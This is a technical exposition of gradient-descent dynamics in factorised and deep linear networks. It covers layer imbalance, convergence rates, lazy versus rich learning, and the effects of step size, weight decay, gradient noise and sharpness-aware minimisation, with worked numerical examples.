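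Matrix sensing generalises completion. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix $W^*$ from $n$ possibly noisy measurements $\langle A_i,W^*\rangle$. In the asymmetric version, the factors $W_2$ and $W_1$ are separate matrices, so they can become unbalanced. A common remedy is to add an imbalance penalty to the loss, such as $\frac18\|W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top\|_F^2$.

Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Convergence Rates of Factorized Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Asymmetric Matrix Sensing*, analysed gradient descent with this penalty when the hidden layer may be wider than the rank of $W^*$. If training starts close enough to a balanced factorisation of $W^*$ and there are enough random measurements, the error after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ is at most a constant times

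$$\frac{1}{\eta t+1/s_{\min}},$$

until it reaches a level that the noise determines. Here $s_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero singular value of $W^*$.

The slow rate comes from the surplus hidden units. A surplus direction is a mode with target strength zero, so under balance its learned strength $u$ follows $\dot u=-2u^2$. It takes 45 units of time to shrink from 0.1 to 0.01, and another 450 to reach 0.001. If the hidden layer's width equals the rank of $W^*$, there are no surplus directions, and Chen and colleagues prove that the error shrinks geometrically down to the noise level.

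The balancing penalty is not always necessary. Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, studied a nonlinear form of matrix completion where entries can be yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a language model answered a question correctly. A spectral method and a refinement step first produce an estimate close to the truth. Gradient descent without the penalty then stays in a well-behaved region around it and converges nearly geometrically to the level of the statistical error.

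Both guarantees require starting near the solution, so neither explains why small random weights lead to low rank. Chen and colleagues summarise earlier results that come closer to explaining this. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi proved that gradient descent from small random weights recovers a low-rank matrix in the noiseless symmetric case, with an accuracy that depends on the size of those weights. Xiong and colleagues proved geometric convergence in the asymmetric case without noise or a penalty, even with surplus hidden units, at a rate that depends on the initial weights.

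## Why unbalanced starts can train faster

Balanced networks tend towards low-rank solutions because their small singular values change slowly. When those singular values are needed to fit the target, this only delays training. In 2021, two papers on two-layer networks showed that imbalance, which earlier convergence proofs had kept close to zero, can remove much of the delay.

### A minimum speed

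Take two layers of one weight each, with product $u=ab$ and imbalance $\lambda=b^2-a^2$. Under gradient flow,

$$\dot u=\sqrt{\lambda^2+4u^2}\;(s-u).$$

The first factor is $2|u|$ in a balanced network, so it is tiny when training starts near zero. In an unbalanced network it never falls below $|\lambda|$, because gradient flow keeps $\lambda$ constant. If $s=1$ and training starts at $u=0.01$, the balanced network takes about 2.30 units of time to learn half of the mode, while a network with $\lambda=2$ takes about 0.33. Near the solution the factors are 2 and 2.83, so the two networks' speeds are much closer, and imbalance mainly shortens the initial plateau.

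Imbalance also makes the modes appear closer together in time. For the target $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ and a decoupled start at 0.001, the strong mode reaches half strength at time 1.33 and the weak one at 3.45 if the start is balanced. If both modes have $\lambda=2$, these times fall to 0.27 and 0.33.

Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, turned the scalar equation into a guarantee. Let $u_0$ be the starting product and $m=\max(|s|-|s-u_0|,\,0)$ the scalar deficiency margin. The product never gets closer to zero than $m$, so the loss falls at least as fast as

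$$e^{-2\sqrt{\lambda^2+4m^2}\;t}.$$

Either a margin or an imbalance is enough for exponential convergence. In the example, $m$ is only 0.01, so the guaranteed rate is 0.04 for the balanced start, compared with 4 for the unbalanced one.

### Two layers of matrices

*Understanding the Dynamics of Gradient Flow in Overparameterized Linear models* (Tarmoun, Franca and colleagues, 2021) analyses two-layer networks without assuming small, balanced or decoupled weights. It finds that convergence speed depends on the size of the imbalance and the spectrum of the data. For whitened inputs, square layers and an imbalance of $\lambda I$, the loss eventually decays at a rate of at least $2\sqrt{\lambda^2+4s_{\min}^2}$, where $s_{\min}$ is the strength of the weakest mode.

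A less regular imbalance can also guarantee fast convergence, as Min and colleagues proved in *On the Explicit Role of Initialization on the Convergence and Implicit Bias* (2021). The argument is short for whitened inputs. With $E=\Phi-W$, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\|E\|_F^2=-\|W_2^\top E\|_F^2-\|EW_1^\top\|_F^2 .$$

The right-hand side is at most $-\|E\|_F^2$ times the sum of the smallest eigenvalues of $W_2W_2^\top$ and $W_1^\top W_1$. The imbalance $D=W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top$ limits how small these eigenvalues can be. Since $W_2^\top W_2=D+W_1W_1^\top$ and $W_1W_1^\top$ has no negative eigenvalues, each ordered eigenvalue of $W_2^\top W_2$ is at least as large as the corresponding eigenvalue of $D$. The same holds for $W_1W_1^\top$ and $-D$.

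Write $\mu_k$ for the $k$-th largest eigenvalue of a matrix, counting it as zero if it is negative or does not exist. With $d_0$ inputs and $d_2$ outputs, the level of imbalance is

$$c=\mu_{d_2}(D)+\mu_{d_0}(-D),$$

and the loss falls at least as fast as $e^{-2ct}$. For an exactly balanced network $c=0$, and this theorem guarantees nothing.

Ordinary random weights satisfy the condition if the hidden layer is wide enough. Min and colleagues show that $c$ exceeds 1 with high probability when every weight has variance $1/h$, where $h$ is the hidden width. In a large hidden space, independent Gaussian layers point in nearly orthogonal directions, so neither layer's strength cancels the other's.

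However, a large imbalance does not always help. Suppose a network computes the identity with two hidden units, one for each coordinate. The first unit has incoming weight 0.64 and outgoing weight 1.55, and the second has these reversed. The imbalance is $\mathrm{diag}(2,-2)$, but $c=0$. The multiplier for an error from the first input to the second output depends on the smaller weight of each unit, so it is only 0.83, compared with 2 in a balanced network with the same end-to-end matrix.

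A sharper bound by Min and colleagues accounts for this. Let $p=\mu_1(D)-\mu_{d_2}(D)$ and $q=\mu_1(-D)-\mu_{d_0}(-D)$ be the spreads of the positive and negative parts of the imbalance. For whitened inputs, the rate at which the loss falls is at least

$$-q+\sqrt{(q+c)^2+4\sigma_{d_2}(W)^2}\;-p+\sqrt{(p+c)^2+4\sigma_{d_0}(W)^2},$$

where $\sigma_k(W)$ is the $k$-th largest singular value, or zero if there are fewer than $k$. With equal numbers of inputs and outputs and no spread, this becomes $2\sqrt{c^2+4\sigma_{\min}(W)^2}$, as in the scalar case. In the example with $D=\mathrm{diag}(2,-2)$, it gives 1.66, exactly twice the multiplier of the slowest error.

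Width affects the spread. In simulations with 20 inputs, Min and colleagues found that networks with 30 hidden units had a spread larger than $c$. Their loss fell quickly at first, then more slowly once only the errors in slow directions remained. With 1,000 hidden units, $c$ was larger than the spread, and the loss fell at a nearly constant rate close to the bound.

### The balanced start was slowest

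To isolate the effect of imbalance, Min and colleagues trained four networks that began with the same end-to-end matrix. The task had 100 examples, 400 inputs and one output, and the hidden layer had 500 units. For three of the networks, they rescaled one pair of random layers to standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.02, or 0.05 and 0.2 for the first and second layers, which multiply to 0.01 in each case. The fourth network used a balanced factorisation of the same matrix. This design avoids a problem in the earlier comparison by Arora, Golowich and colleagues, where the balanced and unbalanced starts also differed in the size of their end-to-end matrices.

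All four networks used a step size of 0.0005. The more unbalanced a network was, the faster it converged, and the balanced network was the slowest.

Min and colleagues warn that adding imbalance may not always speed up gradient descent. They used a small step size to approximate gradient flow, but practitioners often choose one close to the largest that keeps training stable. It was not known how imbalance affects that limit.

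For two scalar weights, one can calculate the effect directly. At the solution, the sharpness is

$$a^2+b^2=\sqrt{\lambda^2+4s^2},$$

and gradient descent is locally stable only for steps below 2 divided by this number. Imbalance therefore speeds up the flow and lowers the step limit. The following table compares the time to learn half of a mode from $u=0.01$ with $s=1$, first under gradient flow and then in steps of 0.1 divided by the sharpness. The step counts come from dividing the flow time by the step size.

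| Network | Flow time | Sharpness at the solution | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, $\lambda=0$ | 2.30 | 2 | 46 |
| Two layers, $\lambda=2$ | 0.33 | 2.83 | 9 |
| Two layers, $\lambda=20$ | 0.034 | 20.1 | 7 |
| Single layer | 0.68 | 1 | 7 |

Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 makes training about seven times faster under gradient flow and five times faster with the step size at a fixed fraction of its limit. Raising $\lambda$ further to 20 makes gradient flow almost ten times faster again but hardly reduces the number of steps. With squared loss and a single mode, imbalance can remove the delay that the second layer causes, but it cannot make the network faster than a single layer.

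Imbalance also helps when there are several modes, because it makes different errors shrink at more similar speeds. For square layers with imbalance $\lambda I$, these speeds range from $\sqrt{\lambda^2+4s_{\min}^2}$ to $\sqrt{\lambda^2+4s_{\max}^2}$ near the solution. The fastest limits the step size, and the slowest determines how long training takes. For the target $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$, the ratio of fastest to slowest falls from 3 at $\lambda=0$ to 1.04 at $\lambda=20$. These calculations assume that $\lambda$ stays constant, which large steps do not guarantee.

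### Deeper networks

Min, Vidal and Mallada (2023), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Flow on Multi-layer Linear Models*, extended the analysis to more layers and to any loss $f(W)$ with gradient dominance, meaning that the squared gradient is at least a constant times how far the loss is above its minimum. They proved exponential convergence from suitable starts, at a rate that depends on the imbalances and on the smallest singular value of the end-to-end matrix.

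The result is easiest to understand with one weight per layer. The speed factor of the product $u=w_1\cdots w_N$ is then a sum with one term for each layer, and each term multiplies the squares of all the other weights. The largest term leaves out the smallest weight. Order the squared weights from largest to smallest as $v_1\ge\dots\ge v_N$. The differences $v_i-v_N$ depend only on the conserved imbalances, and the speed factor is at least

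$$\sqrt{\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N-1}(v_i-v_N)\Big)^2+\big(N|u|^{2-2/N}\big)^2}.$$

The second term is the balanced speed factor. The first is a floor that remains even when $u=0$.

This floor is extremely sensitive to the size of the imbalance in a deep network. Suppose ten weights have evenly spaced squares, the smallest of which is zero. The floor is about 709 if the spacing is 0.5, but about 0.0000007 if the spacing is 0.05. For comparison, a balanced ten-layer network at $u=0.01$ has a speed factor of 0.0025. The zero weight doesn't get stuck in either case, because its gradient depends on the product of the other nine weights, which are all nonzero.

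The large speed factor is of limited use in practice. For squared loss, the speed factor at the solution equals the sharpness, so the first network needs step sizes below about 0.003. In a talk on these results, Min said that the large speed-ups apply to gradient flow, and that in practice such starts are linked more to exploding gradients.

The work also includes bounds for two and three layers of matrices. For the exponential loss, which is common in classification theory and lacks gradient dominance, the same approach gives a slower guarantee, with the loss falling in proportion to $1/t$.

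### What the earlier theorems left out

The deficiency-margin theorem requires near-balance, yet the balanced network was slowest in the experiment. These results are compatible because the theorem estimates speed from the end-to-end matrix alone and includes imbalance only as an error to keep small. For two scalar weights, such an estimate has to hold even for the slowest way of splitting $u$ into $a$ and $b$, which is the balanced one.

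With matrices, a proof based on $W$ alone needs the requirement to exclude some unbalanced networks. For example, the network with imbalance $\mathrm{diag}(2,-2)$ corrects one error with a multiplier of 0.83, below the minimum of 1 that the theorem's estimate would give for $W=I$. Min and colleagues include the imbalance in their bound instead, and show that a positive margin is sufficient for two-layer gradient flow whatever the imbalance. The guaranteed rate can still be low if the spread is large.

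Their bound also explains why the asymmetric start of Wu and colleagues trains fast. With two layers, that start has $D=-I$ and $c=1$, which again gives the rate $e^{-2t}$.

Imbalance affects convergence again when the steps are finite. The earlier counterexample with weights 90 and 0.009 has a sharpness of about 8,100 at the solution, so the step must be below about 0.00025. This is why gradient descent diverged with a step of 0.1 but converged with 0.0001. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) has the same contrast for general depth, as its convergence theorems for gradient flow do not involve balance, but the step sizes that guarantee convergence of gradient descent depend on it.

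Even weaker assumptions are enough to prove convergence without a stated rate. *On the Convergence of Overparameterized Problems* (De Oliveira, Jatkar and Sontag, 2025) uses the compositional structure of linear networks to derive global convergence properties of gradient flow for a broad class of cost functions.

### Exact solutions between balance and extreme imbalance

Dominé and colleagues derived how each layer changes throughout training, which a bound on the loss does not show. Their result applies to two-layer networks with imbalance $\lambda I$, and assumes whitened inputs and a hidden layer exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and output.

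Their solution follows from a small change to Fukumizu's equation. With $R$ again the stacked layers, $W_1W_1^\top$ and $W_2^\top W_2$ now equal $\frac12(R^\top R-\lambda I)$ and $\frac12(R^\top R+\lambda I)$. Substituting these into gradient flow gives, for $P=RR^\top$,

$$\dot P=FP+PF-P^2,\qquad F=\begin{pmatrix}-\frac\lambda2I&\Phi^\top\\ \Phi&\frac\lambda2I\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is again a matrix Riccati equation, with the solution

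$$P(t)=e^{Ft}R_0\Big[I+R_0^\top\Big(\int_0^te^{2Fr}dr\Big)R_0\Big]^{-1}R_0^\top e^{Ft}.$$

For a mode of strength $s$, the matrix $F$ has eigenvalues $\pm\sqrt{s^2+\lambda^2/4}$, which set the exponential rates in the solution. For two modes with strengths 3 and 1, the positive eigenvalues are 3 and 1 at $\lambda=0$, but 10.44 and 10.05 at $\lambda=20$. A large imbalance makes these rates nearly equal, so the learning curves change from separate sigmoids to nearly identical exponentials.

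The imbalance also determines what the two layers contain after training. These are their final values for the target $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ with square layers:

| $\lambda$ | $W_1^\top W_1$ | $W_2W_2^\top$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\mathrm{diag}(3,\,1)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(3,\,1)$ |
| 20 | $\mathrm{diag}(0.44,\,0.05)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(20.44,\,20.05)$ |
| $-20$ | $\mathrm{diag}(20.44,\,20.05)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(0.44,\,0.05)$ |

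In the balanced network, both layers reflect the strengths of the modes. At $\lambda=20$, the first layer still reflects them but is small, and the second layer scales both modes almost equally. At $\lambda=-20$, the second layer is small and reflects the strengths, while the first scales both modes almost equally, so the hidden layer's representation of the inputs barely depends on the task.

Theorists usually detect lazy training with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a gradient step on one example changes the prediction for another. In these networks, the kernel depends on the sum of contributions from $W_1^\top W_1$ and $W_2W_2^\top$. If training starts near $W=0$ with $\lambda=20$ or $-20$, the large layer dominates this sum, and the kernel changes by less than 5%. By this criterion, both unbalanced networks are lazy, even though the small layer learns the structure of the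 task.

This shows that small initial outputs do not guarantee rich learning. Dominé and colleagues distinguish the absolute scale of the weights from their relative scale across layers, and both affect the regime. Their solution is relevant to some standard starts. For example, LeCun initialisation sets each weight's variance to one over the number of inputs to its layer, and a network initialised this way approaches $\lambda$-balance in a suitable infinite-width limit. The network cannot approach $\lambda$-balance if the hidden layer is much wider than both the input and the output, because the imbalance then has rank at most $d_0+d_2$ and cannot be a non-zero multiple of the identity.

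### How the sign and the width matter

The sign of $\lambda$ made little difference to speed in these examples because the layers were scalar or square. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, showed how it matters in a network with many inputs, one hidden unit and one output. Let $\mathbf a$ be the incoming weights and $b$ the outgoing weight, so that the end-to-end vector is $w=b\,\mathbf a$ and $\lambda=b^2-\|\mathbf a\|^2$. With equal learning rates for both layers,

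$$\dot w=-\big(b^2I+\mathbf a\mathbf a^\top\big)\nabla L(w).$$

The multiplier is $b^2+\|\mathbf a\|^2$ along the current direction of $w$ and $b^2$ in every perpendicular direction. The values below are for $\|w\|=1$.

| $\lambda$ | Along $w$ | Perpendicular to $w$ | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.2 | 10.1 | lazy |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | rich |
| $-10$ | 10.2 | 0.1 | delayed rich |

With a large positive $\lambda$, which Kunin and colleagues call an upstream start, the outgoing weight is large and nearly constant. Training mostly changes the incoming weights, and $w$ follows nearly the same path as in a single-layer model. From a balanced start, the length and direction of $w$ both change substantially, and so does the tangent kernel.

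With a large negative $\lambda$, a downstream start, the incoming weights are large and hard to turn. The outgoing weight quickly finds the best multiple of the current direction, and then progress nearly stops. If the target has length $s$ and its angle to $w$ is $\theta$, whitened inputs give

$$\frac{d}{dt}\cos\theta\approx\frac{s^2}{|\lambda|}\cos\theta\,(1-\cos^2\theta).$$

In this network, more imbalance makes training slower. For $s=1$, $\lambda=-10$ and a start at 60 degrees, the fast phase removes only a quarter of the loss at $w=0$. Turning to within 10 degrees then takes about 23 units of time.

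The level of imbalance $c$ reflects this asymmetry. With one output, $c=\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is positive, but when $\lambda$ is negative, $c=0$ because a single hidden unit cannot provide a large eigenvalue for every input direction.

For wider two-layer networks, Kunin and colleagues give each hidden unit its own imbalance, which is the corresponding diagonal entry of $D$. If these entries are all large and have the same sign, and the starting weights are independent, the network trains in one of the following regimes. The first two rows cover networks whose hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output but narrower than the larger.

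| Network | Large positive imbalance | Large negative imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| More inputs than outputs | lazy | delayed rich |
| More outputs than inputs | delayed rich | lazy |
| Hidden layer at least as wide as both | lazy | lazy |

In an unbalanced start, the larger layer stays almost fixed while the smaller one learns. If the second layer is fixed, the first can produce every end-to-end matrix only when there are at least as many hidden units as outputs. If the first layer is fixed, there must be at least as many hidden units as inputs. When the fixed layer blocks part of the solution, it eventually has to change, which causes the delayed rich phase. As all the imbalances approach zero, all of these networks enter the rich regime. Kunin and colleagues conclude that in linear networks, only balanced starts give rapid feature learning.

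### What the speed costs

A lazy network can fit the training data as well as a rich one, so its disadvantage appears only when several solutions fit. For two-layer networks with imbalance $\lambda I$ and suitable widths, Kunin and colleagues found that the dynamics of the singular values impose an implicit penalty that depends on $|\lambda|$. Near balance, the penalty resembles the sum of the singular values, which favours low rank. At large imbalance, it resembles the sum of their squares, which does not favour low rank.

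Wide random starts have a similar effect in regression. If the examples do not cover every input direction, the part of the first layer that acts on the missing directions receives no gradient and stays at its initial value. Its contribution to the output can still change as the second layer changes. Min and colleagues proved that this contribution stays at zero if, at the start, the frozen part is orthogonal in the hidden space to both the second layer and the rest of the first layer. Training then ends at the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, which a single matrix trained from zero would also reach.

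Wide random layers are nearly orthogonal in this sense. The proof relies on imbalance to make training converge quickly, which leaves little time for the orthogonality to deteriorate. For weights of variance $1/h$, where $h$ is the hidden width, the distance from the minimum-norm solution shrinks like $1/\sqrt h$. Min and colleagues confirmed this in networks with 500 to 10,000 hidden units.

Whether learned features would have given better predictions depends on the data. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) studied this question in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, without varying the imbalance. They took one gradient step in a very wide deep linear network, then fitted a regularised regression on the features of a hidden layer. The step adds to each layer's features a single component aligned with the target, which is stronger in later layers.

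For inputs that vary equally in all directions, these features provably never beat a well-tuned regression on the initial features. They can beat it when the inputs vary much more along one direction and that direction helps to predict the target. Suppose there is one example for every five input dimensions, and that direction has 11 times the variance of the others. The features then provably beat the regression if the squared alignment between this direction and the target, divided by the noise variance, is between about 0.13 and 0.48.

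## How step size, weight decay and the optimiser change balance

The theory so far treats a network's imbalance as a constant set by the initial weights. This is exactly true only for gradient flow on the unregularised loss. Real training takes finite steps, usually on random subsets of the data, and often adds weight decay or replaces gradient descent with another optimiser. Each of these alters the imbalance, and most reduce it.

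### What a finite step does

Take the two-layer network with single weights $a$ and $b$, and write $r=s-ab$ for the error. One step of gradient descent gives

$$a'=a+\eta rb,\qquad b'=b+\eta ra .$$

Adding and subtracting these equations gives

$$b'+a'=(1+\eta r)(b+a),\qquad b'-a'=(1-\eta r)(b-a),$$

and the product of the two is

$$b'^2-a'^2=(1-\eta^2r^2)\,(b^2-a^2).$$

The terms of order $\eta$ cancel, as the conservation law requires. The remaining term, of order $\eta^2$, shrinks the imbalance whenever $\eta|r|$ is below $\sqrt2$.

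Gradient descent with small steps removes little of the imbalance. Training takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$, and each step removes a fraction $\eta^2r^2$ of the imbalance, so the total removed is proportional to $\eta$. For example, with a target of 1 and a start at $(0.005,\,2)$, the imbalance is initially 4. A step size of 0.1 reduces it to 3.94 by the end of training, and a step size of 0.01 removes only about 0.1% of it.

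Larger steps make the error oscillate. Near a solution, each step multiplies the error by about $1-\eta(a^2+b^2)$, where $a^2+b^2$ is the sharpness. If $\eta$ exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness, the error changes sign and grows with each step, so training cannot converge there. The large errors also reduce the imbalance, which lowers the sharpness of the solutions that training can reach until it is low enough for training to converge.

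Gradient flow from $(0.005,\,2)$ leads to a solution where gradient descent is stable only for step sizes below about 0.45. With a step size of 0.6, gradient descent from the same point takes the error from 0.99 to $-1.39$ and then to 1.48 before it decays to zero. The imbalance falls from 4 to 2.59, 0.79 and 0.17 in the first three steps and ends at 0.12.

The same identity shows that the imbalance grows if the error is too large. In the earlier counterexample, with weights 90 and 0.009 and a step size of 0.1, the second step multiplies the imbalance by about $-235$, and training diverges.

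For matrices, let $G_j$ be the gradient for layer $j$. One step changes the imbalance to

$$D_j+\eta^2\big(G_{j+1}^\top G_{j+1}-G_jG_j^\top\big).$$

The added term need not oppose $D_j$, so finite steps can also create imbalance. For example, the initial weights $W_1=0.1J$ and $W_2=0.1I$, where $J$ is the quarter-turn matrix, are exactly balanced. With the target $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$, one step of size 0.1 gives them an imbalance of $\mathrm{diag}(-0.0008,\,0.0008)$.

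### Large steps and the edge of stability

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, proved that large steps can balance a network and still converge. Their main result is for a network with one input, one output and any number of hidden units. Let $\mathbf a$ hold the incoming weights and $\mathbf b$ the outgoing ones, so that the network must reach $\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf b=s$ with $s>0$. For almost every start $(\mathbf a_0,\mathbf b_0)$, gradient descent converges to a global minimum if

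$$\eta\le\min\left\{\frac{4}{\|\mathbf a_0\|^2+\|\mathbf b_0\|^2+4s},\ \frac1{3s}\right\}.$$

Near a very unbalanced solution, the sharpness is about $\|\mathbf a_0\|^2+\|\mathbf b_0\|^2$, so the theorem allows steps almost twice as large as the usual limit.

The solution that training reaches has $\|\mathbf a\|^2+\|\mathbf b\|^2\le2/\eta$, and therefore

$$\|\mathbf a-\mathbf b\|^2\le\frac2\eta-2s .$$

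In the proof, training has two phases. At first the steps are too large for the network to converge to the nearby solutions, and $\|\mathbf a\|^2+\|\mathbf b\|^2$ tends to fall, though sometimes only on every other step. Once the network reaches a flatter region, it converges.

The bound can be very loose. In an experiment with ten hidden units and $s=1$, Wang and colleagues started from norms of 18 and 0.09 and used the largest step size that the theorem allows, about 0.0122. The bound guarantees a final distance $\|\mathbf a-\mathbf b\|$ of at most 12.7, but the actual distance fell from 18.0 to 0.015. Wang and colleagues also proved convergence for approximating a multiple of the identity by a matrix of rank 1. For general matrices, they observed the balancing effect in experiments.

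An even larger step can exceed the stability limit at every solution. Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues studied this case for networks of any depth in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025). The edge of stability is a regime often seen in neural networks, where the sharpness rises to about $2/\eta$ and then stays near that value while the loss fluctuates.

They first identified the flattest solution for a single mode. If layer $i$ has strength $a_i$ and the product of the strengths is $s$, the sharpness is

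$$\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{s^2}{a_i^2}.$$

The geometric mean of the terms is $s^{2-2/N}$ at every solution. Since an arithmetic mean is never smaller than a geometric mean, the sum is at least $Ns^{2-2/N}$, with equality only when all the strengths are equal. The balanced solution is therefore the flattest, and a step size above $2/(Ns^{2-2/N})$ makes gradient descent unstable at every solution. For a target with several modes, the strongest mode sets the sharpness at the balanced solution. If that sharpness is below $2/\eta$, a network at the balanced solution stays below the edge of stability. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why the sharpness of ordinary networks often rises less on simple tasks.

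Their balancing theorem covers square networks whose last layer starts at zero and whose other layers start at $\alpha I$. For a mode of strength $s$, let

$$\frac{2}{Ns^{2-2/N}}<\eta<\frac{2\sqrt2}{Ns^{2-2/N}} .$$

If $\alpha$ is small enough, the difference between the last layer's squared strength and that of any other layer never grows, and it shrinks whenever the product is below its target. Because the product keeps crossing the target, the difference tends to zero. With two layers, $s=1$ and $\eta=1.2$, $\alpha$ must be below about 0.41.

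In the same example, the product of a balanced network ends up alternating between about 0.53 and 1.30. Applying the scalar identity to the errors at these two values shows that each pair of steps multiplies a small imbalance by $3-2\eta$, which is 0.6 here. The loss never reaches zero at this step size, so Ghosh and colleagues suggest lowering the step size after the oscillation has brought the network to a flat region.

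According to a second theorem, if $\eta$ is above the stability limit for the strongest $p$ modes but below the limit for the rest, those $p$ modes alternate between two values and the others stay at their targets. In an experiment with three layers and modes of strength 10, 9.5 and 9, the limits are about 0.0309, 0.0331 and 0.0356. Oscillations began at these step sizes and grew as the step size increased. When all three modes oscillated, the difference between the layers fell steadily to zero.

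The theorems assume that the layers' singular vectors already match each other and the target. This reduces training to separate scalar problems, so the theorems do not show whether large steps also align mismatched layers.

### Weight decay

Weight decay adds the penalty $\frac\mu2\sum_j\|W_j\|_F^2$ to the loss, which adds $-\mu W_j$ to the velocity of every layer. The contributions from the loss still cancel in the imbalance, while the extra term shrinks $W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1}$ and $W_jW_j^\top$ at the same relative rate. This leaves

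$$\dot D_j=-2\mu D_j,\qquad D_j(t)=e^{-2\mu t}D_j(0).$$

The law holds for any depth, any data and any smooth loss. Under it, exactly balanced weights stay balanced, and every entry of the imbalance shrinks at the same rate.

When $\mu$ is small, the network learns faster than it balances. With $\mu=0.01$, the network that starts at $(0.005,\,2)$ gets close to its unbalanced solution within a few units of time. It then drifts along the curve $ab\approx1$ towards equal weights, and its imbalance halves every 35 units.

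Lindsey and Menon study these two movements separately. Their learning flow is gradient flow on the loss for an already balanced network. Their regularising flow reduces the sum of squared weights by steepest descent while holding the end-to-end matrix $W$ fixed. In a two-layer network with one weight per layer, $a$ and $b$, the regularising flow runs along the hyperbola $ab=W$, and the learning flow runs along the lines $a=b$ and $a=-b$.

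They proved that the regularising flow multiplies every imbalance by $e^{-2t}$, provided that $W$ has full rank. Balanced weights have the smallest sum of squares for a given $W$, so the flow moves towards this minimum. Ordinary weight decay also shrinks $W$, but this shrinking does not change how fast the imbalance decays. This is because the part of the penalty's gradient that changes $W$ is perpendicular to the set of weights with the same $W$, and moving in those directions conserves the imbalance, as gradient flow does.

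They also derived a flow that reduces the squared imbalance itself without changing $W$. With the convention $D_0=D_N=0$, it is

$$\dot W_j=2\,(D_jW_j-W_jD_{j-1}).$$

One could use it to balance a network before training without changing the function it computes. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) generalised the minimum-norm description of balance to tree tensor networks, where tensors on a tree replace the chain of matrices, and proved that gradient flow preserves the minimum-norm condition there too.

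Weight decay, unlike large steps, changes which function the network learns. In a two-layer network, the smallest possible value of $\frac12(\|W_1\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2)$ for a given product $W=W_2W_1$ is the nuclear norm of $W$, so the penalty favours solutions with a small nuclear norm. For whitened inputs and squared loss, a penalty with coefficient $\mu$ lowers the final strength of each mode by $\mu$ and removes modes weaker than $\mu$. Weight decay therefore adds a bias towards low rank to the objective, similar to the bias that a balanced start produces through the path of training.

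### Gradient noise

In stochastic gradient descent, the loss on each random batch also depends only on $W$, so the terms of order $\eta$ still cancel, and the formula for one finite step holds with batch gradients in place of $G_j$. When each step uses the full data set, the terms of order $\eta^2$ disappear as training converges. If the labels are noisy, the batch gradients stay non-zero even at the best solution, and their effect on the imbalance accumulates.

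In a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, batch noise slowly brings the two weights, $a$ and $b$, into balance. Each step multiplies $b^2-a^2$ by $1-\eta^2g^2$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the batch average of the error times the input. Noise keeps $g$ from staying at zero, so it shrinks the imbalance as a weak, permanent oscillation would.

For wider networks, by contrast, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that noise can drive the network towards a non-zero imbalance that depends on the data. Noise in the gradient of each of the two layers makes that layer stronger, and the imbalance stops drifting when the two effects cancel.

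At the best solution, with no weight decay and with label noise that does not depend on the inputs, the equilibrium for two layers is

$$W_1\bar\Sigma_xW_1^\top=W_2^\top\bar\Sigma_\epsilon W_2 .$$

Here $\bar\Sigma_x$ and $\bar\Sigma_\epsilon$ are the covariance matrices of the inputs and of the label noise, each divided by its trace. If the inputs and the noise each vary equally in all directions, the condition becomes $W_1W_1^\top/d_0=W_2^\top W_2/d_2$, where $d_0$ is the number of inputs and $d_2$ the number of outputs. The layers then share hidden directions, but their strengths match only if the network has as many inputs as outputs. With ten inputs, one output and an end-to-end vector of length 1, the squared strength is 3.16 in the first layer and 0.32 in the second, which gives an imbalance of $-2.85$ in the direction that carries the signal.

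In deeper networks, the equilibrium need not be exactly balanced, even when the numbers of inputs and outputs are equal. Ziyin and colleagues found an equilibrium in which every middle layer is the same multiple of an orthogonal matrix, and all the differences between modes are in the first and last layers. For the target $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$, with three layers and unit-variance inputs and label noise, the strengths compare with those of a balanced network as follows.

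| | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1.44, 1 | 1.44, 1 | 1.44, 1 |
| Noise equilibrium | 1.54, 0.89 | 1.26, 1.26 | 1.54, 0.89 |

In experiments with two-layer linear networks, stochastic gradient descent reached the predicted equilibrium, while full-batch gradient descent from the same initialisation ended more than a factor of ten away from it. In a deeper linear network trained on MNIST, the middle layers converged to the same norm whether or not they started with equal norms.

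Given enough time, noise therefore replaces the starting imbalance with a value that the data determine. The speed depends on the step size divided by the batch size. If this ratio is small, the network fits the data first and its imbalance drifts afterwards. If the network can fit every example exactly, the noise vanishes at the solution and the drift stops, possibly before the imbalance reaches that value. Weight decay also pulls the imbalance towards zero, so training with both leads to a compromise between zero and the value that noise alone would give.

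The noise equilibrium can be sharper or flatter than the solution gradient descent reaches, depending on the data. This contradicts the common view that gradient noise always leads to flat solutions.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is designed to find flat solutions directly. Before each step, it moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights.

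The effect on two scalar weights takes only a short calculation. If $\tilde r$ is the error at the displaced weights, then in the limit of small steps and for small $\rho$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}(b^2-a^2)=-\frac{2\rho\,|\tilde r|}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}\,(b^2-a^2).$$

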